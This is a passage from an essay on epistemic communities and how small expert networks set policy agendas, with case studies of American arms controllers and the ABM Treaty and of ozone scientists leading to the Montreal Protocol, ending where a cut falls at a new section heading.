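# Epistemic communities and how small expert networks set AI policy agendas

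## What an epistemic community is and how it gains influence

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem and why it matters, and who want governments to act accordingly. Political scientists developed the idea around 1990 to explain why governments with different interests sometimes settled on the same policy, as they did over nuclear arms control and the ozone layer. The idea is also relevant to AI policy because a fairly small set of think tanks, university centres, funders and researchers now advises several governments on it.

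A minister who does not understand a technical problem cannot easily work out what the country stands to gain or lose from it. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that for a growing number of problems, states did not know what their interests were or how best to pursue them, and that in many of these cases a small group of specialists told ministers what those interests were. Much of the theory of international relations had presumed that states already knew both.

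### Haas's definition

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. They need not be natural scientists, and they may come from several disciplines. Four shared features make them a community. *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) applies the definition to health technology assessment, which weighs the medical, economic and ethical effects of a treatment to help decide whether a public health system should pay for it. The case gives an example of each part of the definition.

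1. Principled beliefs are the values that give the group its reason to seek a change in policy. The assessors hold that public budgets should cover only treatments that are effective, or effective enough for their price.
2. Causal beliefs concern which actions lead to which outcomes. The assessors think that health systems distribute their resources better when they decide on evidence.
3. Shared tests of validity are the criteria by which members judge, among themselves, what counts as knowledge. The assessors accept that one can measure or at least categorise a treatment's benefits and costs.
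4. A common policy aim directs the group's work. The assessors want governments to adopt their method as an answer to rising health budgets.

The practice dates from the 1970s, when hospitals began buying expensive CT scanners and nobody knew how the machines would affect patients or budgets. Health economists, statisticians, public health specialists and some clinicians began meeting at conferences in the mid-1970s and later founded journals. Epistemic communities emerged among them from the 1980s, with members who agreed on enough to want the same thing from governments.

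### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas describes a causal chain that begins with uncertainty, passes through the experts' interpretation of the problem and ends in institutions.

Haas uses "uncertainty" to describe situations where one state's success depends on what other states choose, and where an action has many consequences that people can only partly estimate. Jon Elster, a social theorist whom Haas quotes, observed that decision makers in this position can at most list the possible outcomes, without attaching probabilities to them. Such situations became more common as states took on technical work. Around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 12 ministries each; by 1975 there were 140, with nearly 18 each.

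Leaders do not always notice how little they understand. Often they look for help only after a crisis or shock breaks their habits. Sometimes the experts themselves cause the shock, when newspapers report one of their findings. After a shock, leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in office, and established procedures may stop working.

Leaders then need an interpretation of how a physical or social process works, how it connects with other processes, and what would follow from each of their options. Raw measurements and guesses about other governments' intentions would be of little use to them. The interpretation also shows who would win and who would lose. At this point, advice about causes becomes a view of the national interest, either because the experts name that interest outright or because they describe the problem in a way that lets leaders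 deduce it.

Institutionalisation means embedding a group's ideas in agencies, laws, procedures and staff so that they last after they are first adopted. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they can contribute to policy without waiting to be consulted.

Löblová found every step of this process in Poland. The assessors there ran workshops and training for officials at the health ministry and the public payer. Key members then gained influence inside the ministry and convinced the minister that assessment would help with two urgent problems, complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. The Czech community pursued the same goal just as openly but did not achieve it, so a good idea and an active group were evidently not enough. Löblová suggests looking at the demand for experts.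 Leaders may want them to solve a pressing problem, lend legitimacy, or support a position the leaders already hold. If leaders want none of these things, more workshops will not give the experts influence.

### Power without the final decision

Ministers make the final choice even when an epistemic community succeeds in influencing policy. The experts' power lies earlier, in agenda setting, which means determining which problems and options decision makers consider. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

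Experts who understand a problem can influence policy by telling a minister that certain responses will not work. The minister strikes those out and chooses among the rest. If the experts rule out seven of ten conceivable responses, the minister still has a real choice, but the experts have made most of the decision. Herbert Simon argued that organisations seldom look for the best option and instead "satisfice", settling for one that seems good enough. This strengthens the experts' influence, because an organisation that searches this way is unlikely to go back for the options its advisers left out.

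An epistemic community can gain influence with only a few members. Haas draws on studies, mostly of American regulation, in which small networks of specialists met outside formal channels, set agendas, drafted alternatives and acted as brokers through whom new ideas reached officials and elected politicians.

Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, describe the development of ideas as a kind of evolution. Experts produce ideas (innovation), governments adopt some and drop others through a political process (selection), and ideas spread to other governments or expert groups (diffusion). Finally, ideas last, mainly through the institutions that the experts helped to create (persistence). The order can vary. Conferences and journals may carry an idea across borders before any government adopts it, or one government may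 adopt it first and its diplomats may then take it abroad. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces roughly the second path for American arms controllers. Experts have the most control over innovation, a good deal over diffusion and much less over selection, which is where many objections to the framework begin.

### Telling the community apart from other groups

Plenty of groups advise governments, and Haas sorts them by asking whether their members share principled beliefs and whether they share causal beliefs.

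| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Principled beliefs shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Principled beliefs not shared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

Economists as a whole are a profession. They share methods and a body of knowledge but do not agree on what governments should do with it. Keynesians, who share both a theory and a programme, could form an epistemic community within that profession. Haas used the politics of whaling to show several of these groups involved in one issue. The cetologists, who study whales, were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition with a cause. Bureaucracies differ from all of these groups because they work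 largely to preserve their missions and budgets. On this view, an expert who takes a government post to advance the community's aims does not count as a bureaucrat.

Haas also distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by their behaviour. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Dunlop (2011), in the literature review *Epistemic Communities*, quotes a slightly softer version from Haas's 1990 book, in which members would retract their advice or suspend judgement.

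Haas gives no example of a community that met this test by withdrawing from a debate. His closest case is that of atmospheric scientists who worked for a company and held to their findings against its immediate economic needs. This shows that they could resist an employer, but not that they would have given up the findings if new data had contradicted them. Haas also describes why members might fail the test. Their institutional ties and informal networks give them moral support, strengthen their commitments and inhibit them from recanting beliefs that their colleagues share.

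A further difficulty is that the members themselves decide, by their own tests of validity, whether an anomaly has occurred. In some fields, no anomaly can turn up. The arms controllers' theories concerned a nuclear war that never happened, yet Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that policymakers treated those theories as proven. It is also easier to find groups that revised their beliefs than groups that withdrew. The specialists behind international food aid, for instance, changed their beliefs over time, and reforms of the aid system followed. The test is probably best treated as an ideal that groups meet to varying degrees, but one can still ask what evidence would make a particular group change its advice.

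### Objections and replies

Leaders may pick experts because of what those experts will say. Haas accepts that politicians sometimes seek advice only to justify a policy they want for other reasons, and that they can use the advice to spread the blame if the policy goes wrong. Dunlop treats groups that decision makers assemble for such purposes as a distinct type. One of her examples is the Delors Committee, which worked out the technical means to a European monetary union that its patrons already wanted. Her research on growth hormones in farming poses an even bigger problem for the framework. Expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence in contrasting ways, and each side's policymakers used the interpretation that suited their policy.

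Experts chosen for political reasons do not always stay within their brief. Haas argues that a community consulted for such reasons may lead policymakers to adopt new goals. Dunlop found some support for this in the hormone case, where European Commission officials at first dealt with their experts in a calculating way but later learned from them more fully. Advisers chosen for political convenience may therefore still have influence, but agreement between a government and its experts is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

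A related complaint is that power decides whose knowledge counts. David Toke said Haas gave experts too much credit at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop replied, in a paper also titled *Epistemic Communities* (2000), that Haas was describing how experts differ from other groups, not ranking them higher. But she granted that the framework did not explain well what happens when experts and other groups meet. She cited Karen Litfin, who held that it neglects the ways scientific information can simply rationalise existing political conflicts. She also cited James Sebenius, who thought that experts prevail by bargaining, as other groups do, until their natural allies have grown into a winning coalition.

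Power may also shape what the experts believe. Funding and career prospects influence which questions they study. A survey of nuclear scientists in America and Europe, cited by Dunlop, found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left–right spectrum. Haas does not dispute such influence, but he denies that all technical advice shares the same bias or that the bias is permanent, since informed study may detect it over time. He may be right about the medium run, but ministers often have to decide sooner. He also does not claim that the experts are correct. He treats a consensus as true for the time being, and he studies the political influence of advice rather than its accuracy. A community can therefore meet his definition and persuade a government even if its advice is wrong.

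Dunlop points out that Haas built the framework on cases where experts had about as much influence as they can ever have, such as the agreement to control pollution in the Mediterranean. Not every case will lead to international coordination. Haas had set out a sound way to guard against this bias: identify the members and their beliefs, trace what they did, work out which credible alternatives their influence ruled out, and compare countries where they were active with countries where they were not. He called the method straightforward but painstaking, and few researchers have used it. Dunlop counted 638 works, across 54 disciplines, that cite Haas's 1992 article. They rarely identify a community by the four-part definition, and most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice. The theory therefore has much less support than its fame suggests, and comparisons like the one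 between Poland and the Czech Republic are more useful than another success story.

### Cohesion and professionalism

Cross tried to repair the framework by dropping the assumption that an epistemic community either exists or does not. In Cross's account, communities vary in strength, depending largely on two linked qualities, how closely their members hold together and how professional they are. Cross proposes four measures. Selection and training matter because stiff competition and long preparation give people both expertise and a common outlook. Frequent meetings, especially small informal ones, build ties. Professional norms give members an agreed way of handling disagreement. A common culture gives them a sense of purpose and identity. The overall pattern matters, so a community need not score high on all four.

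Cross also stops treating uncertainty as a special condition, because she regards it as normal in international politics. Experts are active between crises too, and those who have a voice in a crisis may have earned it beforehand. Cross doesn't limit epistemic communities to people with scientific knowledge either. Diplomats, judges and generals can form them if they share professional expertise and a policy goal that derives from it, but campaigners who act from moral conviction alone cannot.

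The European Union's military committee, made up of senior officers from the member states, is one example of an epistemic community. Its members told Cross that they reach consensus easily because they have similar training and overlapping careers. When their governments instruct them to oppose an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

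This is good evidence that cohesion holds a group together. A group that presents a single view plausibly persuades more easily, but Cross offers that link as a hypothesis for others to test. In the same example, though, an objection that an absent officer's deputy reads from a sheet of paper is unlikely to be given much consideration. Cross expects strong social bonds to help a community overcome its internal differences of substance, but some of those differences may have been worth keeping. If cohesion does make advice more persuasive, it would do so even when the advice is wrong.

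### Common blind spots

A common blind spot is an error or omission shared by all the experts whom several decision makers consult, so nobody warns them about it. When one government's advisers overlook something that another's have noticed, the two governments may discover the mistake by comparing the advice they received, but this doesn't help with a common blind spot because both groups of advisers share it.

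Advisers who share the same training and models are more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that five governments each consult one adviser, and that each adviser has a one in five chance of overlooking a certain danger. If the advisers err independently, all five governments miss the danger with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 cases. If the advisers all learned the subject from the same people and reason from the same model, so that they always err together, the probability is one in five. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. In either case, a minister sees five matching opinions and will be inclined to count them as five confirmations.

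This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Governments look for the best-qualified people, who have often trained in the same places. Those people apply their field's tests of validity honestly, and work that fails the tests is ignored even when it contains a warning that the accepted work lacks. They rule out options that seem hopeless given their causal beliefs, and they spread their ideas abroad because they think the ideas will do good. Ministers asked for advice because they did not understand the problem, so they cannot easily check any of this, and Haas doubts that outsiders can evaluate a community's claims to validity.

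An epistemic community's success can further weaken the checks on it. Dunlop distinguishes five ways leaders learn from experts. They may update their beliefs on new information, come to share the experts' outlook, use expertise to gain an advantage, borrow its authority, or follow it out of habit. Leaders follow out of habit once a community has become established in institutions, earned their trust and removed the sense of uncertainty that made them ask questions. Dunlop thinks this is most plausible where a subject is technically complex and the political stakes are low or stay hidden.

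## American arms controllers and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave almost all of their territory open to each other's nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two places with interceptor rockets, its capital and one field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one place each. The thinking behind the treaty came from a small group of American strategists and scientists who had concluded, around 1960, that a country could be safer without missile defenses. Adler traced their idea from academic seminars to the White House and then to Moscow. Because the community was national, it had to persuade its own government first and then a hostile one.

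### Strategists and physicists

The arms controllers came from two backgrounds. Some were strategists, many of them economists and mathematicians, who had worked at RAND, a corporation that did research for the US Air Force. Others were natural scientists who had built radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War and later advised presidents. By the late 1950s most of the leading figures were at Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Adler notes that experience in a big wartime laboratory or one of the military's summer studies was still a useful qualification for a scientific adviser decades later. In Cross's terms they were a cohesive group, since they had similar careers and often met in small groups.

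The arms controllers disagreed about disarmament. Some hoped that the nuclear powers would eventually give up their weapons, while others thought this an illusion and wanted to make the existing arsenals less dangerous. They shared a programme for the next few years, which they called arms control. Scientists who favoured disarmament supported it as a temporary measure. Adler therefore describes the community as a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals, and he uses the case to ask how much coherence an epistemic community needs. This one needed to agree on its near-term programme but very little on its long-term goals.

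The scientists had not always opposed defences. In the early 1950s at least twenty physicists from MIT joined Project Charles, a study of continental air defence, and concluded that the country could and should defend itself against Soviet bombers. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, later directed the staff of the Gaither study, which examined how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He wrote that its conclusions convinced him that no defence, however large, would prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. Wiesner changed his mind because of his own research, as Haas expected members of an epistemic community to do.

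### How a defence could make war more likely

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND and Harvard, supplied the central idea. Two countries may go to war even though neither wants to, because each fears the other is about to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial danger in this way, even if both players were rational and understood their predicament.

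Some invented numbers show how it could. Suppose that a country loses 100 units if the enemy strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it loses 60, because the enemy's surviving missiles hit back. If neither strikes, it loses nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy will strike. On average, the country loses 100*p* if it waits and 60 if it strikes, so if it wants to minimise its average loss, it will strike only if *p* is above 0.6.

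Now suppose both countries build missile defences. These would do little against a full, well-planned first strike, but they could stop many of the scattered missiles an enemy fires back after absorbing one. Say the loss from striking first falls from 60 to 20, while the loss from being struck stays at 100. A country will now strike if *p* is above 0.2.

1. Country A sees a 10 per cent chance that country B plans to attack for reasons of its own. This is below 20 per cent, so A waits.
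2. A knows that B has the same low threshold, and that a false alarm could push B over it. A puts the chance of such an alarm at 15 per cent.
3. A's estimate of the danger rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235, which is above 0.2. A now has a reason to strike.
4. B can work all of this out, so B has more reason to strike than it had at the start.

Without the defences, an estimate of 23.5 per cent would have left A far below its 60 per cent threshold, and B would have been much harder to alarm.

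The arms controllers also argued that missile defence could accelerate the arms race. The cheapest answer to an enemy's defence is to build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. The enemy then faces more missiles and may want a bigger defence.

On this view it is good to protect one's weapons, because the enemy then gains little by attacking them, and bad to protect one's people. It seemed to follow that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, and should not defend its own cities even if it could. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that most senior officers thought such theories "odd".

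The theory also clashed with ordinary ideas of disarmament. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) pointed out that concern about surprise attack could be a reason to allow more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a country needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate. If both sides have 100 missiles and one side fires all of them, about 50 of the other's survive. If a treaty has cut both sides to 12, about six survive, and a first strike begins to look safe.

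Arms control of this kind had a political advantage over disarmament because a president could adopt it without seeming to weaken the country. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, presented cooperation with the enemy as a way to improve the country's own military position, and hoped the armed services might come to support it.

### From Sputnik to the Senate

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America, so the launch was the kind of shock that Haas thought would make leaders turn to experts. President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Wiesner was among its first 18 members.

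In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva for a conference on preventing surprise attack. The Western delegates had prepared technical papers, and according to Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist whom Adler cites, they often said they expected to convince the other side by logical argument. The Soviet delegates wanted to discuss politics. The conference ended without agreement, but preparing for it had made Americans think hard about surprise attack. Schelling credited official interest in the subject with much of the recent change in thinking on arms control.

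The new ideas reached a wider public in the autumn of 1960, when *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to arms control. Adler reports that a 20,000-copy printing of an enlarged edition sold out in 1961, which was unprecedented for such a specialised work.

Several members of the community then joined the Kennedy administration. Wiesner became the president's science adviser. William Foster, who had led the American delegation at the surprise attack conference, became the first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961. The agency gave the community a permanent base inside the government. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up the hotline, a direct link that Schelling and others had proposed so that leaders could clear up a false alarm before acting on it.

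The community's most important convert was Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what seemed to be an interceptor missile, which American officials called Galosh, and pressure grew for an American system. McNamara had come to believe that each side's weapons provoked the other's, and he warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear arms. In a speech in September 1967 he argued against a large defence but announced a small one called Sentinel, which was planned for 17 sites and which he justified as protection against China. The decision was a compromise because, although the experts had persuaded McNamara, the president also had to deal with Congress and the military chiefs.

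The scientists now took their case to the public. Wiesner and Herbert York, a physicist who had also served on the advisory committee, had argued against missile defence in a 1964 magazine article, which Paul Nitze, a senior official, called "outrageous". In 1968 and 1969 scientists testified against the system in Congress. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, admired how carefully they separated the questions science could answer from those that needed political judgement. Herman Kahn, a strategist on the other side, complained that the debate had been one-sided, with about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke in public opposing missile defence.

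President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. It used the same components, but mainly to protect missile silos instead of cities. In August the opponents lost in the Senate by one vote, but Nixon had already moved the system towards what the arms controllers' theory allowed, since defending silos protects a country's ability to retaliate. After such a close vote, the programme was also unlikely to expand to defend the whole country, so Nixon gave up little when he traded it away in 1972. Gerard Smith led the American delegation at the talks, but Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who had written for the 1960 issue of *Daedalus*, also bargained with Moscow through a private channel.

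### How the idea reached Moscow

The arms controllers had begun trying to influence Soviet scientists several years before the official talks. They did so mainly through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both blocs, much as unofficial dialogues now bring together American and Chinese AI scientists. At the meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Soviet officials then regarded defending the population as plainly good. Adler tells of a Soviet delegate who heard an American argue against it and thought the interpreter had made a mistake.

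Smaller meetings gave the Americans time to explain their views. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led a Soviet–American study group on disarmament that met for ten years from 1965. Jeremy Stone, an American arms control campaigner, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to the physicist von Hippel (2013). Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, came to agree with the Americans and helped persuade their government. Kubbig (1998), who drew on sources that nobody had examined systematically, found that Pugwash helped the two sides start talking and gave them a place to do so, but that its influence had clear limits.

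There is good evidence that American scientists changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, but much less evidence on whether those scientists then persuaded their leaders. The Soviet scientists had personal access to the leadership, and Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Doty group in December 1967, but hardly any record survives of what the scientists told their leaders. Soviet negotiators later used the American arguments. They may have believed them, or they may have used them because that was the easiest way to reach an agreement with the Americans.

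An episode from the 1980s suggests that the Soviet scientists, at least, were sincere. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a large missile defence programme, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. A few months later a group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel then chaired. They recalled that American physicists had convinced their Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Stone drafted the reply, which said they had not. By then the Soviet scientists had held this view for some fifteen years, and the American government had begun to abandon it.

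Adler remarked that the process had a hegemonic quality. Influence ran almost entirely from the Americans to the Soviets, and the two governments negotiated in terms that American experts had devised. Later research supports this remark. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) studied the next round of major talks, which led to a treaty on long-range weapons in 1991. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Cameron concludes that the American meaning won, and that Washington used the concept to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour. This suggests that an expert idea may serve the stronger side even when it is put forward for everyone's benefit.

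### An "imaginary" science

Adler claims that nuclear strategy was an "imaginary" science. The strategists had no wars between nuclear powers to study, so they reasoned from models, war games and invented scenarios. Schelling, who had trained in the 1940s to build economic models, analysed deterrence in a similar way, as a system that either returns to balance after a disturbance or moves further and further from it. The strategists could check whether such a model was consistent, but they had no war between nuclear powers to test it against.

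The continued absence of war did not settle the dispute over deterrence, because mutual vulnerability, American superiority in some weapons, or the lack of much reason for either side to attack could each have explained it. The 1980 Christian Science Monitor article *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* reported that hawks and doves could both find quotations and statistics to support their opposite readings of Soviet intentions. Only a nuclear catastrophe could have proved either side right. The political scientist Lebow compared the dispute to theology.

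Adler also claims that such theories could come true because people acted on them. If both governments believe that missile defences are a preparation for attack, building them will frighten the other side, as the theory predicts. If both believe that neither will use nuclear weapons, each has less reason to strike in a panic. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the "self confirming expectations of non-use" were growing stronger every year.

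This gave the conferences with Soviet scientists an unusual importance. By persuading Moscow of the theory, the Americans also made it more accurate. A pessimistic theory could become more accurate in the same way. If each government became convinced that the other planned to fight and win a nuclear war, both would build the weapons for one, and each would then see the other's arsenal as confirmation.

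Von Hippel recounts two arguments against missile defence. The defences would be futile because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive because they would stimulate an arms race. The first claim is largely about physics and engineering, and interceptor tests can provide evidence about it, so the case was not entirely imaginary. The second is about how a foreign government will behave, which physicists had no special training in predicting. But a senator who trusted them on radar and decoys would probably also trust them on Soviet reactions. The careful witnesses whom Brenner admired did something to prevent this, though no one can make a listener separate the two kinds of authority.

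### The rival community

Adler identifies a second community of experts with equally good credentials and its own access to government. Its leading members included Albert Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn, both of RAND, and the physicist Edward Teller. They thought that nuclear war was possible, that a country should prepare to fight one and limit the damage, and that a credible ability to do both was the best deterrent.

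The disagreement dated from the first years of the bomb. In 1946 Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the military must now be to avert wars instead of winning them. The same year, William Borden argued in a book that nuclear weapons only reinforced the classic principles of strategy. He expected enemies to spare each other's cities and attack military bases.

Despite their later quarrels, both communities wanted forces that could survive a first strike. The arms controllers' own theory started from Wohlstetter's studies in the 1950s, which showed that American bombers were vulnerable on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he attacked the widespread belief that deterrence followed automatically once both sides had nuclear weapons. He too advised the American delegation at the 1958 conference. The two groups disagreed about whether cities should have defences and what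 Soviet leaders intended.

Donald Brennan moved from one group to the other. He had edited the enlarged book version of the *Daedalus* issue, one of the founding texts of arms control. By 1969 he was working with Kahn at the Hudson Institute and arguing for missile defence. He later mocked the doctrine of mutual assured destruction by pointing out that its initials spelled MAD. He objected largely on moral grounds, because he thought a government should care more about keeping its own people alive than about being able to kill the enemy's. Brennan shared the arms controllers' expertise and many of their causal beliefs, but he came to reject the priority they gave to a stable balance over protection.

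The rivalry gave the American government qualified people with a reason to look for mistakes in the prevailing advice, which a single community could not have provided. The mistakes they found were not always real. In the 1970s the Soviet Union modernised its missiles, and the rival community warned that it would soon be able to destroy American silos in a first strike. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, rejects this fear and counts the growing sense of vulnerability in America among the causes of the slide back into confrontation. Lebow describes how members of what he calls the "war-fighting" sect read a Soviet military journal as though it were scripture, and took officers' discussions of what to do if war came as evidence of a plan to start one. Neither community had a reliable way of learning what Soviet planners thought.

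### Would the treaty have come without the experts?

Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, offered an explanation that gives the experts a much smaller role. He argued that mutual deterrence, rather than the invention of nuclear weapons itself, changed the structure of international politics. Once both superpowers could destroy each other and much of the world, they became its joint custodians, which set them apart from all other states and gave them a reason to cooperate. On this account, they might have reached an agreement whatever ideas their advisers had encountered.

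*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a report from the American research organisation CNA, found that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear issues when neither side worries much about who gains more, when policymakers think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Missile defence fitted these conditions well. The systems needed huge radars that took years to build and could be photographed by satellites. Both sides' interceptors were also disappointing, so neither gave up much by limiting them.

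Adler himself lists several other reasons why Soviet leaders signed. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, wanted formal equality with the United States and a stronger détente with the West, and hoped to save money. These motives make it hard to show that the scientists' arguments were necessary.

These explanations account better for the existence of an agreement than for its content. A ban on defending its own cities was not an obvious request for a government worried about nuclear war, short of money and behind in technology, and Soviet officials had found the idea strange only a few years earlier. Haas advised researchers to look for the alternatives that an expert group's influence had ruled out. Here the alternative was a treaty that limited only offensive missiles, and the arms controllers are the most plausible reason the two sides did not choose it. They probably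 had little influence on the agreement's timing.

Adler also held that the two sides came to share an understanding of nuclear weapons. Later evidence supports this only in part. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) presents a 1995 study based on a Pentagon contractor's interviews with retired Soviet defence officials. The officials indicated that the leadership had accepted a deterrent role for nuclear weapons by the late 1960s, and that a 1968 study had found that nobody could win a nuclear war. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and wanted to know whether this was definitely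 an exercise.

Brezhnev's fear of nuclear war did not depend on American theory. There is less evidence that Soviet planners believed the theory's distinctive claim, that a country's own defences are dangerous. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow throughout the treaty's life, while the United States shut its only site in 1976, after a few months of operation. The Soviet stock of nuclear warheads also kept growing quickly after 1972.

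American leaders did not consistently believe the experts' theory either. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses a book by Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who asked why both superpowers, and especially the United States, kept competing between 1969 and 1979 if mutual vulnerability had made competition pointless. Many of the people in charge may not have accepted that it was pointless. The two governments could sign the treaty without sharing the experts' theory, as long as each had its own reason to want the limits.

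The treaty outlasted most of the conditions that had produced it, including the Soviet Union. The network of scientists behind it was useful again in the early 1990s. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, found that contacts made before the Cold War ended were among the main reasons for the first successes of American–Russian nuclear cooperation. The network's influence then declined as Russian scientists lost their resources and bureaucratic interests widened the divisions among its members.

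In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty so that it could build defences against small attacks from states such as North Korea. The arms controllers' theory implied that Russia would respond by building more weapons. Little happened at first, and a month before the withdrawal took effect the two countries had signed an agreement to reduce their deployed warheads. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American decision. The withdrawal was a weak test of the theory, because the new American defences consisted of a few dozen interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Putin's explanation matched the argument that American physicists had brought to Udaipur in 1964. He may have been describing Russia's real motives, or using a familiar American argument to justify weapons he wanted anyway.

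## Ozone scientists and the Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap industrial chemicals, over about ten years. Although nobody had yet proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, the signatories wanted to protect it because ozone, a gas spread thinly high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

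In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi to argue that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had affected when and how strictly governments regulated CFCs. The ozone scientists' claims about the atmosphere could be checked with instruments, unlike the arms controllers' theories about a war that never happened. In 1985, measurements from Antarctica showed that the ozone scientists' models were badly wrong.

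### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers had used CFCs since the 1930s in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and later to clean electronic circuits. CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous and hardly react with anything, but this stability turned out to make them a threat to the ozone layer.

1. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the lower atmosphere and nothing there breaks them down, so air currents slowly carry them up into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above most of the earth.
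2. Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits the molecules and frees atoms of chlorine.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with more ozone. Because it acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it from the cycle.

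Several scientists had found parts of the link between CFCs and ozone loss before anyone connected them. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, designed equipment that could detect CFCs in the air, but Haas notes that he assumed they were inert and posed no threat. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine could go on destroying ozone for decades. However, they were studying rocket exhaust, and scientists thought the stratosphere held very little free chlorine. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that CFCs would supply the chlorine.

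### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

Molina and Rowland soon went beyond scientific journals and held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a boycott and a ban of CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant.

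*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes the response. CFC manufacturers ran full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But some aerosol companies, beginning with SC Johnson, sold CFC-free sprays and advertised against their competitors. Almost every American company had switched by the time regulators banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, but most of Europe made no change.

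Congress had meanwhile set a low standard of proof. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to show that damage had occurred, which helped the scientists a great deal because they had a theory but no evidence of damage yet.

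International talks made less progress, because each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide aerosol ban. The European Community, which had capped its production capacity in 1980, wanted a cap, which would have left its factories room to grow. In March 1985, 34 countries settled for the Vienna Convention, an agreement to cooperate on research and exchange information. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, among substances that might modify the ozone layer.

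### Who the community were and how they worked

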